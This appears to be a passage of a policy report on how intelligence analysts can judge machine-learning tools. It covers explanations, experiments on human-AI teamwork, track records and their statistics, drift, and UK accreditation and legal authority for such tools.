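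The report also gives five guidelines for explanations: they should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit their audience, involve the person receiving them and, where necessary, help that person act. The guide for developers shows how involvement could work. Someone refused a bank loan could ask what would happen if his outgoings were lower, and an analyst could likewise change one feature and see how the score changes. This "what-if" testing would have distinguished the two models with identical Shapley credits, because deleting the port's name gives a score of 0.3 in one and 0.45 in the other. The guide recommends showing only a subset of features, since people can hold about five to nine in working memory at once.

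### Explanations for different readers

*Please explain the need for explainable AI* (2018), a post from Deakin University's A2I2 institute in Australia, illustrates why the audience for an explanation matters. A decision-support system analyses thousands of satellite images and reports that an area is the enemy's base. The commander wants to know why the system chose that location. The data scientist who trained the model could explain the algorithms, but her explanation would be far too technical for him.

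The data scientist needs to find and fix faults, so she wants attributions over many cases, the make-up of the training data and a breakdown of errors by input type. An explanation of a single flag is of little use to her unless it leads her to a pattern, as the newsgroup headers did.

An analyst judging a single item needs to know which parts of it drove the model's output, how confident the model is, whether the item resembles the training data, and what would change the result. She also needs access to the original image or message. CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves* argues that explanations should also cover why a decision was reached and how it affects people's beliefs and actions. Much of that information has to come from colleagues, because the model has no access to it.

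Oversight bodies have to establish whether an agency used a tool properly and who answers for the result. For this they need records of the tool's purpose, the data it used, the people who approved and relied on it, and any challenges to its output. A heatmap would be of little use to them. The Alan Turing Institute describes a "responsibility explanation", which identifies the people involved, alongside plain-language accounts of how a system works. CREST's guide for managers holds the people who manage the process, not the tool's users or developers, accountable for collecting the inputs and setting the aims of the analysis. The guide also cautions that a simplified stand-in model, built to show which features matter in one case, may not hold for other cases. Such a model would therefore be a weak defence of an agency's whole programme.

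Giving each reader suitable information is sensible, but people may not use it well. Researchers have tested this directly, mostly with members of the public.

### Experiments in which explanations did not help

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed the bigger crowd. Participants sometimes saw a model's recommendation, and sometimes they could, or had to, watch short videos about the model's design, training data, measured performance and prediction in the case at hand. Without advice, people got 58.7 per cent of the animal questions and 71.9 per cent of the crowd questions right. Wrong advice cut their accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks. The videos did not improve accuracy. Making people watch them raised agreement with the model by 8 points on the crowd task and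 by a statistically insignificant 3.7 points on the animal task.

Half the recommendations in this study were wrong by design, although the videos gave the models' accuracy as 72 to 93 per cent. Participants who believed those figures had good reason to follow the advice over their own guesses, so the experiment exaggerates how foolish they were. Many people also followed wrong animal predictions that came with very low, nearly equal probabilities for both animals, which is stronger evidence of poor judgement. After watching the video about the prediction, participants who were stronger in mathematics tended to reject these predictions more often, while those who were weaker tended to accept them more often, but only some of these differences were statistically significant.

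Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, identified a flaw in earlier research that had favoured explanations. Those studies used models much more accurate than the people they advised. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1 per cent, people with an explained model 74.6 per cent, and the model alone 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have looked like an improvement, and it would have been better still to leave the people out. (Across 106 experiments, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.)

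The researchers chose test items on which people and the model were about equally accurate, then recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer and book reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Everyone with AI help saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. People shown only the recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time, the model 84 per cent, and people with this help 89 per cent. Adding highlighted words gave 88 per cent, no real difference, and explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve results either.

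The averages hid two opposite effects. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right, but on beer reviews and admission questions they lowered it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, accuracy when the model was wrong was about 5 per cent higher with explanations than with the model's confidence alone. People working alone got most of those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the model's mistakes and become warier.

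### Experiments in which explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, objected that such studies use laypeople or simplified tasks, and ran two experiments with professionals. Siemens factory workers inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from the model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the areas behind the score.

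Heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on defective and faultless items) from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, and the radiologists' from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. These are large gains, but people with heatmaps only narrowly beat the model alone, which scored 95.6 per cent on the factory task and 82.2 per cent on the radiology task.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, also found a benefit from explanations. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some received advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 46 per cent of the time without advice, 68 per cent with advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and an explanation. Only 19 people received advice alone. Nobody saw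 a confidence score, so this was an easier comparison than the one Bansal and colleagues used.

Each participant in the group given explanations saw two kinds. One listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals.

| Study and group | What changed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | Heatmap added to score | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
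| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Heatmap added to score | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, public | Similar meals instead of ingredient list | 81% → 78% | 48% → 63% |

Only the factory workers improved on both counts. The radiologists gained because they stopped overruling the model when it was right, but they also rejected fewer of its mistakes. That may be a good trade-off for a hospital, but it would be a loss for an intelligence service that keeps analysts in the process to catch the model's errors.

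The meals experiment also shows why asking users what they prefer is a poor way to choose an explanation. People caught more errors when the AI showed them similar meals, yet 65 per cent said they trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Another 183 people only had to predict what the AI would decide, a common shortcut in this research. Most of them preferred the similar meals, but they did equally well with both explanations. Neither the ratings nor the prediction task would have revealed which explanation helped people catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful ones did.

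### Hood's studies of intelligence staff

Few of these experiments involved anyone who works in intelligence. One that did is reported in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. Hood asked 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery to count four-door sedans in blurry images, with help from an AI's count. One group saw a single recommended count. The other saw a statistical table for six models and had to pick the best-fitting model to get its count. Among the 47 analysts who finished, those with the table were off by 3.94 cars on average, and those with the single count by 6.06.

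In a further experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted errors in texts. Half of them could choose between a simple and a detailed format, and 68.1 per cent of those chose the simple one. People who had a choice did as well in either format as people Hood had assigned to the detailed one. Of those with a choice, 89 per cent finished, compared with 45 per cent of those assigned to the detailed format.

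Hood concludes that letting people choose the level of detail may matter more than adding detail, but there are reasons for caution. The AI's numbers were random values scattered around the true count, so no explanation could have helped anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The detailed group did not follow the advice more closely. Hood infers that participants worked harder, which is plausible for people made to read a dense table, but this would be an effect of effort, not of understanding the model. More than half of those without a choice dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most diligent. The monograph also prints the same two averages for errors and for self-rated reliance in the second experiment, so one pair is probably a mistake.

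The finding on completion is more reliable because dropout was itself the outcome. Analysts who can adjust a tool may be more likely to keep using it, which is useful if the tool is good.

### When an explanation helps someone catch an error

How much an explanation helps an analyst depends on how often wrong outputs also come with convincing explanations, which helps explain these mixed results. Suppose a tool's flags are right 80 per cent of the time, and an analyst finds the explanation plausible for 90 per cent of the right flags. If she also finds it plausible for 80 per cent of the wrong ones, a flag with a plausible explanation is right with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.16), or about 82 per cent. That is barely higher than the original 80 per cent, though she may feel much surer. If she finds the explanation plausible for only 20 per cent of the wrong flags, a flag with a plausible explanation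 is right about 95 per cent of the time, and one with an implausible explanation is right only a third of the time.

That happens least when the explanation points to something a person can check. The factory workers' heatmap marked a spot on a circuit board, which they could compare with a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component was missing. They took no longer than workers without the heatmap. A shadow on a lung is harder to judge by looking, and questions about the future are harder still. The British government guide *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* gives the example of predicting where an enemy will attack. Even if the explanation highlights a real troop movement, the forecast may still be wrong.

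The person also has to know enough to recognise a bad reason. The book reviewers could spot the model's mistakes because they could do the task themselves, and Suresh's participants with stronger mathematics made better use of a suspicious probability. This suggests that explanations may not enable junior staff to supervise a model in a field they don't know.

Even an expert has to make the effort to check an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their participants accepted wrong advice that came with ingredient lists because checking the lists was tiring. In a separate study, 11 other people did the same task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals. Most people in the earlier experiment had preferred the ingredient lists, and the difference may have arisen because talking made the 11 examine the explanations. The researchers also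 cite a study in which people who had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice made more accurate final decisions than people under any arrangement without that step. An analyst could likewise write down her own reading of an image before she sees the tool's label, though she could hardly do this for thousands of images a day.

An explanation's faithfulness matters most when the fault lies in the model's method. An unfaithful explanation can still lead an analyst to a false statement she can check, but it will not show her that the model relied on a planted hint or a patch of desert. She also cannot tell from one explanation how often wrong outputs come with equally good explanations. To find out, someone has to count such cases among past outputs already known to be right or wrong.

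## Track record: what past performance can justify

A track record is the documented results of a tool's earlier use on comparable tasks. Hughes and colleagues list it among the things that can help analysts gauge a model's accuracy and come to trust it. But people often disregard a good record, and some records that give people confidence are only weak evidence of accuracy.

### The camouflaged soldier

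*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments for the US Army in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of Fort Sill, Oklahoma. About half the slides contained one, and each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second. The students had help from a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned each picture for signs of a person.

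In one experiment, students saw a detector's verdict on each slide before giving their own, and knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They erred on about 27 per cent of the slides it got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it. That is true of the error rates, but a good aid is seldom wrong. At these rates, students using a 90 per cent accurate detector on 100 slides would make about 12 errors where it was right and only 3 where it was wrong.

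In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the detector's answer. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's on ten slides drawn at random, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among those who knew that the detector had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In one experiment, 23 per cent of the students explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

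Most of these students disregarded an exact score over 200 trials of the same task, a better record than most analysts will see. The stakes were low, though. A student who was wrong on 20 per cent of the slides, and whose detector was wrong on 10 per cent, gave up only 50 cents on average by relying on her own answers instead of the detector's.

Part of the reason may be that people remember errors better than successes. *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a 2003 paper, reports three studies with the same kind of slides. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it. A 2002 paper by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, on nearly 275 students, suggests that people expect automation to be perfect and so judge its mistakes more harshly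 than a person's.

Publishing a tool's track record can help. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research showing that when people had begun to ignore an alarm after too many false ones, telling them how trustworthy it was reduced the problem. They also cite a simulation of an orange-juice plant whose operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after a failure. Out of habit, then, people may keep relying on a tool after it performs badly, or keep avoiding it after it performs well.

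Even people who use a good aid tend to use it inefficiently. Earlier research had found that people got less out of such aids than a statistically ideal user would, and Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied aids that were right 93 per cent of the time. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews estimated that aids begin to help at about 70 per cent reliability, but warns that this figure averages over very different studies. A record of the software alone therefore doesn't establish how well analysts will do with it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend measuring the performance of the person and the machine together.

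### The order in which errors appear

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether early errors do lasting damage to trust. The 111 participants saw 40 pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a heatmap and a label from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, while the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

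The novices trusted the classifier about equally whether they saw its right or wrong labels first, and they overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and hardly raised it. One of them noticed that the accuracy "got much better towards the end" but had given up on the system by then.

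The experienced participants' average trust was much higher when the right labels came first, but this alone does not prove that they were biased. Someone who simply reported the share of labels that had been right so far would give eight ratings averaging 80 per cent with the right labels first and 17 per cent with the wrong ones first. The participants' final accuracy estimates are better evidence of bias. Everyone had seen the same 40 labels by then, but experienced participants who had seen the right ones first still gave higher estimates.

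Distrust did little harm here, since the classifier was wrong more often than not. It would do more harm if a good translation tool happened to garble three messages in its first week and the most knowledgeable analysts stopped using it. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users a mixture of right and wrong outputs at the start. The result for novices raises a different problem. People who can't recognise errors can't record them, so two years of use by satisfied junior staff may not establish any track record.

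### Pilots and ground collision avoidance

When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) calculates that an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept what the researchers considered a healthy scepticism. They tended to attribute its faults to hardware problems.

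Pilots can learn from this record because the outcomes are hard to miss. If the system saves a pilot who has passed out in a dive, the squadron will hear about it. A pilot also knows at once if the system pulls up for no reason, and if it fails to pull up, investigators can examine the wreck. An analyst may wait years to learn whether a flagged message mattered, and nobody may ever read an important message that the tool did not flag. Pilots' trust based on experience is therefore likely to be better founded than analysts', even if both tools are equally reliable.

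### Fifty uses without an error

A short record is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to assume, even when every outcome is known. Suppose an analyst has used a tool 50 times and it has been right every time. If its true error rate is *p* and the uses are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.058, so at the 95 per cent confidence level the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

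After *n* uses without an error, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on a system's error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Bringing the limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 uses without an error, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

By the same method, one error in 50 uses, rather than none, raises the limit from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent. That justifies somewhat less trust, but hardly the loss of trust in reliable aids that the soldier experiments found.

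All this assumes that somebody checked the 50 outputs against the truth. If the analyst's checks catch only half of all errors, the limit rises to nearly 12 per cent. It also assumes that the uses were independent. Fifty correct sentences from one telephone call, with one speaker and a clear line, are closer to a single trial than to 50. (An analyst who accepted 50 outputs and heard no complaints has no record in this sense, though she may well feel that she has one.)

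### Rare messages

A long record can also mislead if the material in it differs from the analyst's current material. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages matter. A triage tool with 90 per cent recall flags 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 messages that don't matter. Of the 1,089 messages it flags, 90 matter, a precision of about 8 per cent.

Suppose the developers tested the same tool on 1,000 messages, half of them relevant, because a test set with one relevant message in a thousand would have been slow and expensive to assemble.

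| | Test set | Live messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Relevant messages | 500 | 100 |
| Relevant messages flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Irrelevant messages flagged | 5 | 999 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |

The tool has not changed, and both precision figures are correct. If π is the share of messages that are relevant, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, precision is π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*). An analyst can estimate the precision for her own material if she knows the recall, the false-alarm rate and roughly how rare relevant messages are, but she can't do so from the test precision alone.

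The tool has cut the analyst's reading from 100,000 messages to 1,089 while keeping 90 of the 100 relevant ones. Its precision is only 8 per cent, so she opens about 11 irrelevant messages for every relevant one and may soon stop opening the messages it flags. Whether this performance is good enough depends on how much harm a missed message would do.

The ten missed messages are much harder to find because they are among the 98,911 that the tool did not flag. If she read 1,000 of those at random, she would have about a nine in ten chance of finding none of the ten. Testers can instead plant messages they know to be relevant and count how many the tool flags, but the result then applies only to the sort of message they thought of planting.

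### Confidence in the case at hand

Figures such as precision and recall are averages, but an analyst wants to know whether the tool is right about one message. A confidence score can separate past cases where the tool was usually right from those where it often wasn't, if the score is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the tool is right.

*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor DCS, studied how people use a model's confidence scores. Online, 130 people checked ten pages of cat and dog photographs that a model had already labelled. They had 15 seconds for each page of 15 photographs, about three of which had the wrong label. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every photograph that still had the wrong label. A green border meant that the model was at least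 80 per cent confident, and a yellow border meant that it was less confident. Half of the conditions used a calibrated model, and the other half used an ordinary one that was highly confident whether or not it was right.

Participants then described the experience in their own words. Compared with people using the ordinary model, those with the calibrated model wrote at least four times as often that it was accurate when it was confident, and at least three times as often that they trusted it. Many of them concentrated on the yellow borders, while people with the ordinary model more often checked every photograph by hand. Knowing where to look helps a great deal when there is only one second per photograph, and an analyst facing 1,089 flagged messages is in much the same position.

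The evidence is suggestive at best. Meyers and colleagues report differences in how often a theme came up but do not give the counts, and one comment could count towards several themes. They also note that ordinary models often misclassify unfamiliar things with high confidence, which is the case that matters most in intelligence work. Their calibrated model is meant to help with this because its training includes examples from outside the known categories. But every photograph in the experiment showed a cat or a dog, so the study did not test that benefit.

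People also respond to confidence scores whether or not anyone has verified them. Spain (2009) had 115 people search simulated radar images for hidden targets with advice from an imperfect aid. The aid's confidence and its status as an "expert" or a "novice" both affected how much they trusted and followed it. An agency that displays a score without checking it against results is therefore likely to change how much its analysts rely on the system without good reason.

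### How a record goes out of date

A model's past performance is evidence of its future performance only while conditions remain similar. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Vela and others, who found that machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91 per cent of the cases they tested, as the data the models processed came to differ from their training data. This is known as drift. The figure doesn't measure how fast or how far accuracy fell, so an agency can't use it to decide how often to retest. A model that analyses satellite images of airfields may stay accurate for years, while one that interprets a smuggling network's slang may become unreliable within months.

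Drift can be hard for an agency to detect in its own tools. Hughes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects, then gives higher confidence scores to the biased material it helped bring in. If a tool leads collectors to watch one port, most of the new messages will concern that port, and the tool will do well on them. Its record will improve even though the agency is learning less about other ports.

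A new task can invalidate a track record as completely as new data can, even if the software and its users stay the same. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon and, out of habit, chose the first match on the computer's list. This time the first match was in Bogotá, behind them. The computer turned the aircraft towards Bogotá, and it hit a mountain. Choosing the first match had presumably worked on many earlier flights, but only because the nearest beacon had been at the top of the list.

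Adversaries have a reason to make a tool's track record misleading, a problem that factories and hospitals seldom face. Suppose the smugglers learn which words attract attention and change half of their messages. The triage tool now flags 45 relevant messages a month instead of 90. The analyst can't tell whether the smuggling has halved or the tool is missing half of it, and the first explanation is more comforting because it leaves the tool's reputation intact. The rule of three doesn't account for this, since it treats errors as chance events with a fixed probability. A tool with 3,000 faultless uses can fail on the next 20 if somebody has designed them to defeat it.

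Finally, the supplier may change the model. Suppose the old version of an image classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and the new version labels 93 correctly. The new version could have corrected eight of the old errors and introduced five new ones. It is more accurate overall, but the new errors may be on the kind of images that experienced analysts have stopped checking.

### Language models that last a few months

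This problem is most acute for commercial language models, because suppliers replace them quickly. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. An old version usually stays available for some time after it is replaced, and an agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep it for longer. But few users will want to go without the improvements for long.

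Four months is not much time to build a track record. An office that fully checks ten outputs a week would check about 170 in that time. Even if all of them were right, the error rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, and the office would then start again with a new model. The old model's results are some guide to the new one's, since the same company built both with similar methods, but the office would need to test how good a guide they are.

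One remedy is to keep past questions whose answers the office has since confirmed, and test each new version on them before anyone relies on it. This saves most of the work of starting again. The test becomes less reliable over time, however, because a newer model's training data may include accounts of the events in the stored questions. A correct answer might then be recalled from that data, and recall would not help with a new crisis. The office should also repeat the test when it changes the model's instructions or the documents the model can search, because the earlier results depended on these as well as on the model.

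### From many measurements to one rating

A minister will not read a table of error rates, however good the record is, so Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the record in stages. Analysts would start with several technical measurements, such as error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". The rating would help them choose among the standard terms that British assessments already use for probability and analytical confidence.

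There is a practical case for giving decision-makers a short rating of a machine-learning system. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed the output of a fictitious classifier during a threat to an election. Only a minority asked about matters such as the system's past use or technical evaluation, and one participant felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision. British intelligence assessments already condense a great deal of uncertainty about human sources into a few agreed phrases, so adding a rating for the system would fit existing practice.

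The reduction can nevertheless discard the information that matters most. The triage tool described above makes 1,009 mistakes in 100,000 messages, ten misses and 999 false alarms, so it sorts 99 per cent of the messages correctly. Another tool might miss all 100 relevant messages and raise 909 false alarms. It also makes 1,009 mistakes, and its accuracy is exactly the same. If both tools repeat these results every month, their consistency is the same too. One finds nine-tenths of what the analyst is looking for and the other finds nothing, yet they would get the same rating. (A program that flagged no messages at all would be 99.9 per cent accurate and would get a better one.)

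In this example, "accuracy" means the share of messages that a tool sorts correctly. An agency could avoid the worst of the problem by using a measure that gives more weight to rare, important messages, but no single figure can show both how much a tool misses and how many false alarms it raises.

Combining accuracy with consistency also hides the difference between a tool with a long record of mediocre results and one with excellent results that vary from month to month, since either could be rated "medium". The analyst should look for corroboration in the first case, and in the second find out what was different about the bad months. The rating also doesn't obviously account for the length of the record, so 50 faultless uses might be rated the same as 3,000. And because it describes the model's general performance, a minister could not tell from it that today's image shows a vehicle unlike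 any in the test.

Hughes and colleagues guard against this in part by holding the analyst responsible for evaluating the underlying measurements and by asking that further technical detail be available to any decision-maker who wants it. The single rating is therefore meant for the reader of the finished assessment. But a busy analyst who receives another team's product may see "high statistical confidence" and not check the measurements behind it. One line beside the rating, giving the number of checked cases and the date of the last test, would show her whether much of a track record supports it.

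Some models have no track record to draw on. Participants in the same study asked how anyone could build credibility for a model that suits only one very specific situation and may never be used 50 times, let alone 300. Confidence in such a model has to come from tests before its first use and from people with the authority to judge the results, which is why Hughes and colleagues also propose formal accreditation.

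## Formal approval, legal authority and assurance

An analyst who hears that a tool is "approved" may take this as a reason to rely on its output. Whether it is a good reason depends on what the approval covers. In an intelligence service, "approved" can mean any of four things, and different people decide each one on different evidence.

| Meaning of "approved" | Who usually decides | What they examine |
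|---|---|---|
| Lawful to use on this data | Lawyers, ministers, judicial commissioners | The purpose, the data and the intrusion into privacy |
| Secure enough for the network | Security staff | Leaks, tampering and access |
| Technically tested | Data scientists | Error rates on test material |
| Fit for this task | The organisation that uses the tool | The errors that matter here and what they would cost |

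Suppose an intelligence service lawfully obtains 4,000 documents from a suspected bomb-maker's laptop and runs a summarising tool over them. Its lawyers are satisfied, and its security staff have cleared the software for the classified network. Testers have checked 500 of the tool's sentences against the original documents and found 490 accurate. An analyst then uses the summaries to find out whether the group has chosen a date for an attack.

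The analyst can't learn from the word "approved" on a log-in screen how the tool was tested or which tasks it suits. The testers counted false statements but not omissions, so the tool would get a perfect score if it summarised a long chat log accurately but left out the one line that named a date. It is lawful, secure and tested, but unfit for her task, though it might work well for giving a newcomer a rough idea of what the laptop contains.

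### British standards for analysis

Britain already has standards for finished intelligence assessments. After the Butler Review the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose Common Analytical Standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war added in 2016 that decision-makers must understand how robust the evidence is. The Probability Yardstick sets the standard terms for probability, with "likely" meaning roughly 55 to 75 per cent.

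Machine learning can help an assessment meet one of these standards while making another harder to meet. A complex model may make an assessment more comprehensive because it covers material that nobody has time to read, but less auditable because nobody can trace how it reached its result. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a model tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material while analysts believe they have covered everything relevant.

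An analyst also cannot simply copy a model's score onto the Yardstick. The judgement "It is likely that the country is preparing a launch" is about intentions, and it depends on much more than a score of 0.7 that a photograph shows a missile launcher.

### What senior officials asked for

The standards do not specify how much assurance a minister or senior official needs before acting on intelligence that came partly from a model. Hughes and colleagues studied this between June 2023 and January 2024. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran the tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials, using a fictional classifier.

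The 16 officials examined the classifier's output much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that people could not interpret. Whatever their technical knowledge, they wanted strong assurance about the model's performance and integrity. They also wanted a briefing beforehand and an expert in the room. One official would not make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Those who knew most about the technology led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it.

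The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would use its output to start an investigation or direct the collection of more information, but they did not consider it enough by itself to justify high-stakes action. For that, they wanted corroboration from other open or secret sources that people could interpret.

Independent corroboration can greatly raise the probability that a classifier's result is correct. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign government runs a network of social media accounts. A classifier flags 90 per cent of foreign-run networks and 20 per cent of domestic ones. After a flag, the probability of foreign control is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 53 per cent. A human source then reports foreign control. Such sources report it for 60 per cent of foreign-run networks and 10 per cent of domestic ones, so the probability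 rises to 87 per cent. But if the source merely heard about the classifier's result from a colleague, the probability stays at 53 per cent. An official who asks for corroboration therefore also needs to ask whether it is independent of the classifier.

The exercise used one scenario and an imaginary system, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The exercise also did not vary the amount of assurance between groups. The study is good evidence of what officials ask for, but weaker evidence of what would change their decisions.

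Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes more familiar. They may be right, but familiarity alone would be a poor reason to ask for less, since the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were familiar with their system.

### Accreditation at two levels

At the time of the study, Britain's intelligence agencies had detailed internal policies on AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for the AI systems it used. Several officials in the exercise favoured a formal scheme for approving models, and Hughes and colleagues proposed one with two levels.

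A central programme would accredit systems for intelligence analysis and assessment. Each system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases and what its developers had done about them. PHIA would help write the requirements, and technical authorities in the intelligence community and elsewhere in government would supply the expertise for testing. Each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether a system suited a specific problem, and the programme would also accredit that body's process for deciding.

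The division makes sense because the two decisions need different knowledge. A central team can examine once, for every user, how a summarising tool behaves when given misleading text, but it can't foresee that an analyst will use the tool to look for the date of an attack. The analyst's own organisation can, so it is the right place to ask how often the tool leaves things out.

However, the organisation that wants a tool would also judge whether it is good enough. A manager who has paid for the tool and promised results has reasons to approve it. Accrediting the process gives some protection, particularly if outsiders can inspect the decisions and the organisation sometimes rejects a tool. The proposal also leaves open how long accreditation would last and which changes to a model would end it. Suppliers replace language models every few months, so a slow central programme could certify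 versions that analysts no longer use.

The government's published response was vague. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, a news story released with the study on 23 April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The story mentions the recommendations on training and guidance but not the one on accreditation. It is not publicly clear whether the programme now exists. The Ministry of Defence has since issued its own rules for approving AI, but these do not cover the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which belongs to the Cabinet Office. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) notes that agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret. They may do the same with their approval procedures, so the lack of public information is hard to interpret.

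### Legal authority

An agency would still need legal authority to run an accredited tool on particular data. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) sets out the British rules. GCHQ commissioned the study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. Britain's intelligence agencies may obtain and disclose information only as far as their statutory functions require. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most of their digital powers, including intercepting communications and acquiring bulk datasets, which mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. Under the Act, the agencies must consider whether less intrusive means would achieve the same end.

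The Human Rights Act 1998 adds a test of proportionality, which the Supreme Court set out in the *Bank Mellat* case. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that aim. The agency must ask whether it could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim. The measure must also strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

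The rational connection requirement makes the legal decision depend partly on the technical one. If a tool picks out suspects hardly better than chance, it is difficult to argue that running it over a million people's records serves national security. Babuta and colleagues write that the analysis is justified only if the agency is confident enough that the tool will deliver the desired result, and they call for evaluation in live operational conditions. A sharp fall in accuracy could therefore weaken a tool's legal basis as well as its usefulness.

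The converse does not hold. A warrant to intercept a suspect's calls is no evidence that the speech recogniser can understand his accent.

Babuta and colleagues also found a gap in the authorisation process, which concentrates on when an agency collects data, although later analysis can increase the intrusion. An agency might lawfully acquire travel records to trace a few suspects, and years later apply a new model that infers the religion or relationships of everyone in them. The researchers therefore want agencies to reassess necessity and proportionality whenever they apply new analysis to old data. GCHQ's analysts already had to record why each search of bulk data was necessary and proportionate, but that safeguard suits individual searches better than a model that runs continuously over the whole dataset.

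Lawyers disagreed about how seriously machine analysis intrudes on privacy. In a case brought by the campaign group Liberty, both sides accepted that obtaining and keeping data already interferes with the right to a private life, but the British government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selected data for examination. A machine that discards irrelevant messages also spares their senders from having an official read them. But the machine may process material that no human would have had time to open, and a mistaken flag may lead to action against an innocent person.

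The law has changed since 2020. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception, and that the interference increases as the process moves from collection towards examination by an analyst. The case concerned the regime before the 2016 Act, but the reasoning is relevant to automated filtering, which takes place between collection and examination.

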